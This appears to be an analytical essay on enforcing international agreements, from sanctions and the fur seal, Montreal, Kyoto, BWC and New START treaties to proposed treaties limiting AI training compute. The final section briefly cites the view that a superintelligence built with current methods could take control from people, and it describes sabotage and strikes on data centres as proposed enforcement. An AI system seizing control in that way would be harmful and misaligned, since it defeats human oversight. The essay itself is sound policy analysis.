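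Evading sanctions was also expensive. Rhodesia had to sell its exports at a discount, pay middlemen extra for imports and ration petrol for years. South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korea's exports fell by about 86 percent in 2018, when China was enforcing the new sanctions. North Korea has since turned to other sources of money, and the monitoring team attributes to it the theft of at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025. Neither government gave in quickly, which fits the broader finding that UN sanctions constrain their targets more often than they coerce them.

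An unenforced measure can still help people who want to act later. The Darfur embargo has not kept weapons out, but it gives UN experts a reason to investigate shipments and name those responsible, which makes further sanctions easier to impose. In Lebanon, the negotiators of the 2024 ceasefire could reuse the terms of Resolution 1701 because both sides had already accepted them.

Higher costs also encourage a target to make for itself what it can no longer easily buy. Rhodesia built up its own manufacturing under sanctions. UN monitors have found that the Houthis, under an arms embargo since 2015, maintain their arsenal by smuggling and by diverting ordinary commercial parts. The group now assembles attack drones in Yemen and depends less on foreign suppliers than before, so the Council is trying to list the components to withhold from it.

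## Arms control and environmental agreements without a central enforcer

Most of the governments and armed groups that defied the Security Council had never agreed to what it demanded. States that sign a treaty have agreed to its terms, but they don't always comply. Under one treaty, four governments kept their crews from hunting fur seals in the North Pacific for almost thirty years. The Soviet Union began a huge secret expansion of its biological weapons programme within about two years of signing a ban on such weapons.

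### The fur seal treaty of 1911

Northern fur seals spend much of the year on the high seas but breed on a few islands, most of which belonged to the United States and Russia. Hunters on land could kill young males and spare the females, but Canadian and Japanese crews at sea killed whatever they could reach, and many wounded animals escaped or sank. NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, estimates that hunters killed more than 42,000 seals a year in the Bering Sea in the 1890s, mostly nursing mothers. By 1912 the herd on Alaska's Pribilof Islands had fallen to about 216,000.

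An earlier attempt to protect the seals had failed. In 1893 an arbitral tribunal created a closed season and a 60-mile protected zone around the Pribilofs, but its rules bound only the United States and Britain, which then conducted Canada's foreign relations. Japanese crews could hunt inside the zone, and a Canadian owner could escape the rules by registering a ship elsewhere.

In July 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain agreed to ban sealing at sea throughout the North Pacific. The *Convention between the United States and other Powers* (1911) allowed any party's naval officers to seize an offending ship outside another party's waters, but only the ship's own country could try the crew. All four governments closed their ports to ships that hunted seals at sea. They also refused to import skins from the protected herds unless the country that owned the breeding ground had certified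 them.

The United States and Russia compensated Canada and Japan by promising each of them 15 percent of the skins taken on their islands. Japan had a small herd of its own and promised 10 percent each to the United States, Canada and Russia. The United States also gave Britain and Japan advances of $200,000 each, which it could recover later in skins.

Every party then had something to lose by cheating. A Canadian captain who hunted at sea risked his ship and had few places to sell his catch, and his government risked its share of the harvest on land. If the United States had stopped delivering skins, Canada and Japan would have had little reason to keep their crews at home. Because the import bans covered London, the centre of the fur trade, they also discouraged countries outside the treaty from starting to hunt seals. In *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*,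 Barrett lists this deterrence among the reasons the treaty succeeded.

The Pribilof herd grew to about 2.2 million by the 1950s. The American harvest on land rose from 15,862 seals in 1923 to 95,016 in 1941, when a 15 percent share came to about 14,250 skins.

Once 14 years had passed, any party could end the convention for everyone by giving a year's notice. Japan did so on 23 October 1940 (U.S. State Department, 1940). The American embassy suspected that Japan wanted revenge for the United States' withdrawal from a trade treaty, or expected large profits from sealing. But the embassy also noted that Japan had been asking to revise the convention for years, and that American import rules would probably keep out skins that Japanese crews took at sea.

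The four countries (with the Soviet Union in Russia's place) signed a new convention in 1957, which lasted until 1984. If a member broke it and the parties couldn't agree on a remedy, any one of them could end the whole agreement with nine months' notice. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, calls this a very strong punishment because every country would lose if open hunting resumed. The threat was also believable, which it can be among four countries but would not be among a hundred.

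The herd later shrank, this time because hunters killed about 315,000 females on land between 1956 and 1968 under a plan that the parties had approved. The parties' scientists had wrongly expected a smaller herd to be more productive.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol has almost ended production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although Barrett's model predicts that a treaty among nearly two hundred countries will achieve little. The best known of these chemicals are CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Twenty-four governments and the European Community signed the protocol in 1987, and every UN member now belongs.

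Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade in CFCs with non-members. A government that refused to join would therefore lose suppliers and customers, and would lose more as other countries joined. Members also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs. They threatened to ban products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics. They never had to impose that ban. Barrett thought the restrictions probably broke world trade rules on discrimination, but no country had complained.

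Poorer countries had done little of the damage to the ozone layer and had other uses for their money. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members created a fund to pay poorer countries' additional costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Barrett argues that the fund made it fair to threaten countries that stayed out. The fund also created a new enforcement problem, because somebody had to make sure the rich countries paid.

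The trade threat may also have worked against a member. In the mid-1990s Russia announced that it couldn't stop producing CFCs on time, and the other members implied that they would restrict trade with it. Russia closed its factories by the end of 2000, but donors also paid it to do so, which makes it hard to tell how much the threat contributed.

### The return of CFC-11

The most serious known violation of the Montreal Protocol involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, and came after production seemed to have ended. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, and the gas's concentration in the atmosphere was falling steadily while old foam and equipment leaked what remained.

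In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. Old foam was unlikely to have started leaking so much faster, so someone was probably making new CFC-11. The measurements suggested a source in eastern Asia.

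Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11 in foam. The gas was cheaper than the legal substitutes.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source by combining wind models with measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations downwind of China. They estimated that emissions from eastern China averaged about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The stations could not detect emissions from much of the world, so the source of the remainder is still uncertain.

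China's government inspected foam makers and seized some illegal CFC-11, though much less than the atmospheric data implied. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced the head of one foam company to ten months in prison. By then the emissions had already fallen:

| Emissions of CFC-11 | 2008–2012 average | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 7,200 tonnes a year | 5,000 tonnes |
| World | Close to the 2019 figure | 52,000 tonnes |

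Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. Emissions from eastern China were 10,000 tonnes a year lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017. Most of the remaining emissions come from old foam and equipment, and the illegally made foam will add to them for decades.

No member imposed a trade ban on China. The managerial school can fairly claim this as a success, since compliance followed publicity and help with monitoring. But the violators were companies, and the Chinese government had little to gain by protecting them. China also received money from the protocol's fund, which had approved $150 million in 1999 to close the country's CFC factories, so the other members had funding they could withhold.

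Even so, about five years passed between the rise in emissions and the first published evidence of it. In the two-state model, a five-year lag raises the discount factor required for restraint from 0.5 to about 0.87. Damage to the ozone layer builds up slowly, so the delay would only postpone its recovery somewhat.

### The Washington naval limits

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 to stop an expensive race to build battleships. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five agreed to start no new battleships for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to fortify most of their Pacific islands any further.

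The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, but a battleship is hard to hide because it takes years to build in a large shipyard, though its true size is easier to conceal. The naval arms race also moved to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit, until the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit them in 1930.

Japan accepted a lower limit on its navy than the United States and Britain in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty because it could not have won a building race against the American economy. Many Japanese naval officers resented the terms, and they gained influence at home after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. Japan's government then demanded equal limits, which the United States and Britain refused. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty ended for all five powers at the end of 1936.

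Leaving was legal, so the others had no breach to punish. They could respond only by building ships themselves, and Japan had decided it could accept that. The notice gave them warning, and the United States began its first new battleship, the *North Carolina*, in October 1937, eight days before Japan began the *Yamato*. But American officials didn't know that the *Yamato* would be almost twice as large as the old limit allowed.

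### How Canada escaped the Kyoto penalty

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, most rich countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for the years 2008 to 2012. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and the protocol set no limits for China or India. Before it took effect, Barrett criticised its negotiators for concentrating on targets and timetables and neglecting enforcement.

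The members later agreed on a penalty. If a country exceeded its allowance by 100 tonnes, they would take 130 tonnes off its allowance for the next period and stop it selling emission permits. But the country had yet to negotiate that next allowance, so it could ask for a more generous one to make up for the deduction, or refuse to accept a limit at all.

Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 percent above that level. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He said that meeting the target by buying permits abroad would cost C$14 billion. The protocol required one year's notice, so the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012. This was sixteen days before the end of the period the target covered, and Canada never incurred the penalty for missing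 it.

Countries could avoid the penalty without withdrawing. Japan and Russia remained members but refused limits for the following period, so a deduction from their allowances would have had no effect.

Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period had met their obligations, nine of them by buying permits. But emissions in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed with its industry in the 1990s, which made several targets easy to meet and created a large supply of spare permits. The countries that would have found compliance hardest had stayed out or left.

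Barrett reasons that the worst thing a member can do is behave as if it had never joined, so a penalty that deters countries from leaving will also deter smaller violations. Kyoto's penalty applied only to members, so a country could escape it by leaving. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions avoid this problem because they apply to countries outside the protocol.

### A ban on biological weapons that nobody could check

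The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, because President Nixon's advisers thought the weapons had little military value. The convention took effect in 1975 and now has more than 180 members.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. The Soviet Union, one of the three countries chosen to keep the official copies of the treaty, had a veto in the Council.

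In the early 1970s the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox under cover of civilian medical research. At its height, the whole Soviet biological weapons programme may have employed about 60,000 people. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States questioned that explanation in 1980 but never took a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation.

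Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military sites.

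A ban on biological weapons would be hard to verify even with inspectors, because the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a dangerous quantity of a germ can be grown in a small building within weeks. Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss real violations while exposing defence research and commercial secrets.

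The other members of the Biological Weapons Convention could not retaliate by abandoning their own restraint. The United States didn't want biological weapons, so the Soviet government had no reason to fear that the Americans would start a programme if the Soviet one was exposed.

In October 2022, Russia made the first complaint to the UN Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia and China voted for an investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Most governments found the accusation unconvincing, and the proposal fell short of the nine votes it needed. Even with nine votes, the United States could have vetoed an investigation of itself.

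### New START

The New START treaty limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia from 2011 to 2026, though relations between the two countries were poor for much of that time. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. The treaty was self-enforcing because each side kept to the limits on the understanding that the other would too.

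Satellite images can show how many missile silos, submarines and bombers a country has, but not how many warheads a missile carries. New START therefore allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile from the host's list, and the host uncovered enough of the missile for them to count the warheads. To cheat on a large scale, a government would have had to falsify its lists and hope that inspectors never chose a missile with a false entry. The United States and Russia also sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about movements and other changes, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026).

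Neither side could gain much by cheating. Both had submarines that would survive a surprise attack, so a few hundred extra warheads would not have let either disarm the other. Both also kept many warheads in storage and could have loaded them onto existing missiles if the other had started to exceed the agreed limits.

The pandemic halted New START inspections in March 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though his government said it would respect the numerical limits. The treaty had no suspension clause, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. It responded by withholding its own data and notifications and refusing visas to Russian inspectors. It described these measures as lawful countermeasures and promised to reverse them if Russia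 complied.

The American response closely matched the Russian breach, but it didn't restore inspections. Each government then knew less about the other's forces. US officials later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but without inspections they couldn't be sure.

The United States and Russia had used New START's only permitted extension in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump let the treaty expire on 5 February 2026, calling it badly negotiated and saying that it was being "grossly violated" (The Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). He wanted a new treaty that would include China. The newspaper puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and reports that the Pentagon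 expects 1,000 by 2030. China refuses to join until the United States and Russia have made substantial cuts.

In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. After the six months, Kommersant quoted a source who said that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

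On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

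The United States and Russia can still monitor each other's silos and shipyards by satellite, but they no longer have a count of each other's warheads. Each may now plan for a larger arsenal than the other has.

### What separates the agreements

| Agreement | Parties | How visible was a breach? | Gain from cheating | What others could withhold | Notice needed to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
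| Fur seal treaty | 4 | High | Moderate | Skins, ports and markets | 1 year, after 14 years |
| Montreal Protocol | 198 | High, but with a delay | Small for most states | Trade and funding | 1 year |
| Washington treaty | 5 | High for new ships, lower for their size | Large | Only their own restraint | 2 years |
| Kyoto Protocol | 192 | High | Large for some | Very little | 1 year |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Over 180 | Very low | Possibly large | Very little | 3 months |
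| New START | 2 | High until 2020 | Small | Their own restraint and data | 3 months |

The estimates of the gains from cheating are rough judgements, and six agreements that differ in at least five ways are too few to show how much each difference matters. Comparing them can still rule out some simple explanations.

The number of parties doesn't settle whether a treaty works, since the Washington treaty failed with only five and the Montreal Protocol has succeeded with the most members of all. Having few parties did make the fur seal treaty easier to enforce, because everyone would notice if one of them stopped cooperating. But an outsider can undermine a small treaty, and China's growing arsenal helped to end New START in this way.

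Being able to see whether countries comply seems necessary, but it isn't enough to make them comply. The Soviet Union could violate the Biological Weapons Convention for almost twenty years because other countries couldn't see inside its laboratories. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol even though everyone could see its emissions.

The benefits that members can withhold from a violator explain compliance better. Members of the fur seal treaty and the Montreal Protocol could shut a violator out of markets and stop sending it skins or money, while losing little themselves. Kyoto's members could withhold nothing comparable from Canada, which would benefit from any improvement in the climate whether or not it belonged. The parties to the Washington treaty and New START could withdraw only their own restraint, and that threat works only while the violator fears an arms race.

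The length of the notice period doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. A government could leave the Montreal Protocol as quickly as the Kyoto Protocol, but it would have lost trade by leaving Montreal. A long notice period can still be useful for arms limits because it gives the other parties time to prepare. It doesn't help against a state that cheats in secret without withdrawing, as the Soviet Union did by running a biological weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention.

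### Were the successes simply cheap?

A sceptic could say that the agreements that held required little sacrifice, as Downs and colleagues argued about treaties in general. The Montreal Protocol is the best example. FAO cites a 1988 US government study that estimated that taking part would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. The country had already banned CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s. On these figures, the United States would have acted without a treaty, and FAO suggests that the protocol may not have achieved much more than countries would have done separately.

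The sceptic can make a similar case about the seals and New START. According to the National Park Service, the leases that let private companies hunt seals on American and Russian islands had both just ended, which made it a convenient time to change the rules. When New START took effect, Russia reported 1,537 deployed warheads, which was already below the limit.

This argument explains a good deal, but not everything. The American estimate for the Montreal Protocol doesn't cover India or China, which joined only after richer countries had agreed to pay. About $2,200 billion of the American benefit also depended on other countries' cuts, which the trade restrictions and the fund were meant to secure. Thirty years after the protocol was signed, illegal producers of CFC-11 still found it profitable to break the rules, so compliance still cost some producers money.

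The seals are better evidence that the rules mattered. The animals and the hunting nations were largely the same in 1893 as in 1911, but the herd kept shrinking under the earlier rules and recovered under the later ones. The 1911 treaty added Japan, the sharing of skins and the import bans. Sealing at sea had become less profitable by then because so few animals were left, which probably helped get the treaty signed. But low profits can't explain why Canada and Japan kept their crews at home as the herd grew tenfold and sealing at sea would have become profitable again.

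How much a country loses by restraining itself depends partly on the terms negotiators arrange. Canada would have lost by giving up sealing at sea for nothing, but it gained by giving it up in exchange for a share of the harvest on land. This approach works when restraint produces a benefit large enough to share and the parties can withhold that benefit from violators.

The sceptic's case is stronger for weapons. New START held when neither side could gain much from extra warheads, and Japan left the Washington treaty once its leaders believed they would be stronger without it. A share of seal skins can compensate a country for giving up hunting, but it's hard to see what the United States and Britain could have offered Japan in 1934 that its navy would have valued as much as parity with their fleets.

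## Proposed limits on training large AI models and who would enforce them

Several groups of researchers have proposed a treaty that would stop the United States and China from training the most capable AI models. But leaders in both countries could easily decide, as Japan's did about naval limits, that they would be better off without limits on AI, since each government hopes that more capable models will strengthen its economy and armed forces.

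Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, are mainly worried about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody knows how to give such a system goals compatible with human survival, and they think one built with current methods could take control from people and cause human extinction. Experts disagree widely about the danger. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

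A government that shares this worry may carry on anyway, because stopping alone would let a rival overtake it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, others would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, unless the two could stop them too.

Fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to restrain governments, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment stopped cooperating when they were similarly unsure where the threshold for catastrophe lay. A treaty can set a numerical limit on training in place of the unknown threshold. Exceeding that limit wouldn't in itself harm the violator, though, so somebody has to enforce it.

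### What governments have agreed so far

No treaty in force limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Neither sharing test methods nor setting up the channel requires anyone to exercise restraint.

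Presidents Trump and Xi came closer to a mandate when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. But the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

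A binding limit on training looks unlikely for now. Trump says that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and the White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Bessent argues that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Some politicians do want limits, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, who called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

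Scher and his co-authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, accept that governments don't yet have the will to adopt their draft agreement. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, suggests reaching the agreement in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking the AI chips on their own territory. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. The new alert channel resembles part of that second stage, but neither government will learn from it how many chips the other has or what the other is training.

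### The limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a trillion trillion arithmetic operations). Runs below that limit but above a hundredth of it (10²² FLOP) would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit.

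Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. Nobody could recall those that developers have released for download, so the draft lets people keep using existing models but bans further training of them above 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

The draft would also give members 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a facility open to inspectors. Running at full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban threshold, so a cluster small enough to be exempt would be too slow to be much use for training a banned model.

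Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take only 10²⁴ in three years and would no longer fall under the ban. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and chips, and lets officials change the thresholds.

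An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to consent to any active decision. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. The director-general could change the thresholds alone in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Any run between the two thresholds would also need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on the site, so either country could block a run planned by a French company, for example. Scher and colleagues defend concentrating power in these two countries on the grounds that they lead in AI. This would be a lot to ask of France, which is used to having a veto in the Security Council.

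### From a complaint to an attack

A member that suspects another of cheating would first notify that member, the council and the director-general. The suspected member would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer didn't settle the matter, the complainant could ask the council to rule on it or to approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The suspected member would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval.

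If the council found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

Article XII would let a member take Protective Actions without the council's permission if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is building superintelligence or about to start, even if that state never joined the treaty. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

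The acting state would also have to declare publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It couldn't use the attack to annex territory or overthrow a government. The council would review the action, but the draft bases the right to act on self-defence, which raises the same legal problem as Israel's strike on Osirak of whether the threat is imminent.

Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an attacker would have less to prove. This avoids the kind of dispute over intentions that surrounded Iraq's reactor. But a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, smaller than DeepSeek-V3's, could then count as a threat to humanity, and only the requirement of proportionality would protect the developer from an overreaction.

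### When the suspect sits on the council

Suppose American intelligence agencies see signs of a secret training run at a Chinese military site. The United States complains, and China replies that the site is only running existing models. The United States asks for an inspection, but China can refuse because an inspection needs the consent of both council members. China can also block a finding that it broke the treaty by withholding its consent. Article III has no exception for a council member under suspicion, so the United States could block a Chinese complaint in the same way.

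Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has a better rule for stopping them. Under that convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours, so no single government can block one. MIRI's draft could adopt that rule, or take away an accused member's vote. Adding countries to the council wouldn't help, because under the consensus rule each new member could also veto an inspection.

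The United States could still respond alone, but it already withholds some of what it could threaten to cut off. In November 2026 Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was the most advanced China could buy, and that China was ordering few of them. The US Commerce Department had just tightened the restrictions on China again. A treaty that gave China better chips for permitted uses would let the United States threaten to cut them off, but it would also give China more hardware to cheat with.

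China can also withhold exports, such as gallium, germanium and antimony. It had suspended a ban on exporting these minerals to the United States, but the suspension was due to end in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Both governments use export controls in their trade disputes, so either may have little left to withhold when a country breaches an AI treaty.

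The United States could also resume training. That would deter China only if Chinese leaders feared an American superintelligence more than they valued their head start. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, a renewed race would bring on the catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent.

The remaining options are sabotage or a military strike, which the veto can't block because Article XII lets each member act alone. Members would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate against it. But a government that denied cheating would also deny that the attack was proper. The council couldn't settle the dispute, because the United States could block a ruling against its attack and China could block a ruling against its training run. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so misjudging how the other would react could be disastrous.

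Whether the United States would attack depends heavily on how dangerous its leaders think the project is. Suppose they put the loss from a war at 100 and the chance that a strike would start one at 20 percent, which gives an expected loss of 20. Suppose also that a strike would certainly end the project, and that an uncontrolled superintelligence would mean a loss of 1,000. If they see a 10 percent chance of that outcome, leaving the project alone has an expected loss of 100, so they will strike. If they see a 1 percent chance, the expected loss is 10, so they won't.

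Chinese leaders who started such a project would presumably think the risk was low, and they might assume that American leaders privately agreed. The threat would be most believable if both governments had said for years that they considered superintelligence a danger to their survival, but neither government says this now.

A ruling by the council would still be useful, because other countries would then know whom to sanction. Without one, they would probably side with their allies, as they did over whether the UN sanctions on Iran had returned.

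### Other ways to divide the work

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Technical experts at national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models, would choose a threshold of training computation. During development, they would test any model above the threshold, and if they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause.

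Governments might sign this more readily because it would require less of them as long as models seemed safe. But it depends on tests that are still unreliable. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Researchers also disagree about the burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Righetti, another researcher, wants tests that would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, such as a trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. If the institutes had to prove danger, a determined government could continue training while experts argued about the evidence.

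Under the conditional treaty, too, a violator could end up judging itself. Testing for the gravest risks requires access to a model's inner workings, and a government may grant that access only to its own safety institute. The institutes would then have to accept one another's results. For example, the United States would have to rely on a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese military model. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official safety institute, though five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

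Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries whose rules met its standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, much as members of the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. These restrictions could work well against most countries, but excluding the United States or China would be very expensive for the others.

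| Proposal | Limit | Who finds a breach? | Who rules on it? | Who acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese intelligence, with the technical body | The US and China, by consensus | Any member |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Scrutiny above a threshold that safety institutes set | Safety institutes | Safety institutes | Governments, by making developers pause |
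| Trager and colleagues | Licences above 10²⁴ FLOP | The International AI Organisation | The same organisation | Certified countries, by restricting trade |

The proposed thresholds differ widely. Miotti and Wasil suggested 10²¹ FLOP, while PauseAI, a campaign group, suggested 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. The European Union's AI Act also uses the higher figure as the point at which it begins to treat a model as a possible systemic risk. The proposals differ partly because some thresholds trigger a ban and others only oversight. Given this lack of agreement, negotiators couldn't appeal to an accepted scientific figure.

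*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and colleagues, proposes that an international tribunal hear disputes. A court could rule against the United States or China without its consent, but someone would still have to enforce the judgment, as Nicaragua discovered. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues suggested in 2025 that chips should contain tamper-proof limits on computation, which would work even if no government were willing to act. But a country that makes its own chips could leave the limits out, and Bessent says that China is trying to build its own chip industry.

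### Leaving the treaty and ending the limits

A member could leave MIRI's proposed agreement with 12 months' notice. During that year, the council and the technical body could take steps to ensure that the departing member didn't keep the capacity to build superintelligence, and the member would have to cooperate.

Leaving wouldn't free a country from the limits in practice, because only members could have the chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence, and members could take Protective Actions against outsiders. The draft therefore avoids the weakness that let Canada escape the Kyoto penalty by withdrawing. These terms might well restrain a small country that buys its chips abroad. It seems much less likely that the United States or China, having decided to leave, would let the other's inspectors oversee the removal of its chips.

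Scher and colleagues want the limits to end once AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. The conditions they suggest include years of proven success in aligning AI with human goals, wide agreement that the methods work, and strong protection against misuse. They also mention a cautious AI project that the whole world could monitor. Reasonable governments could disagree about whether any of these conditions had been met.

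Members would hold a review conference every three years, but a fundamental change would need the consent of every council member. Either government could therefore keep the limits in place after the other had decided they were unnecessary, much as the United States and Britain did with the trade ban on Iraq. A government that expected this would be more reluctant to sign and later more tempted to leave.

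A fixed expiry date would avoid that problem and, if Fearon's model is right, would also make the terms easier to negotiate. But both governments would know when the limits ended, just as players in a public goods game know which round is the last. Each could spend the final years gathering chips and researchers so that it could start racing as soon as the limits expired. Renewing the treaty well before then would reduce this danger, if both governments still wanted it.

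### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals could restrain each other without any agreement. If a country seemed close to gaining a decisive advantage from AI, its rivals would have a strong reason to sabotage the project, and data centres are vulnerable to attack. The threat of sabotage should therefore deter each country from seeking such an advantage. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed.

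In their account, a rival could begin with espionage and covert interference in a training run, then move to cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to missiles. They recommended that governments make these steps clear to one another in advance and build data centres away from cities.

Deterrence by sabotage has an advantage over a treaty because it needs no council's approval and cannot be vetoed. It ultimately relies on the same threat as MIRI's draft. But it has no agreed threshold for when a project becomes intolerable, and no routine inspections that could reassure a rival before it attacked.

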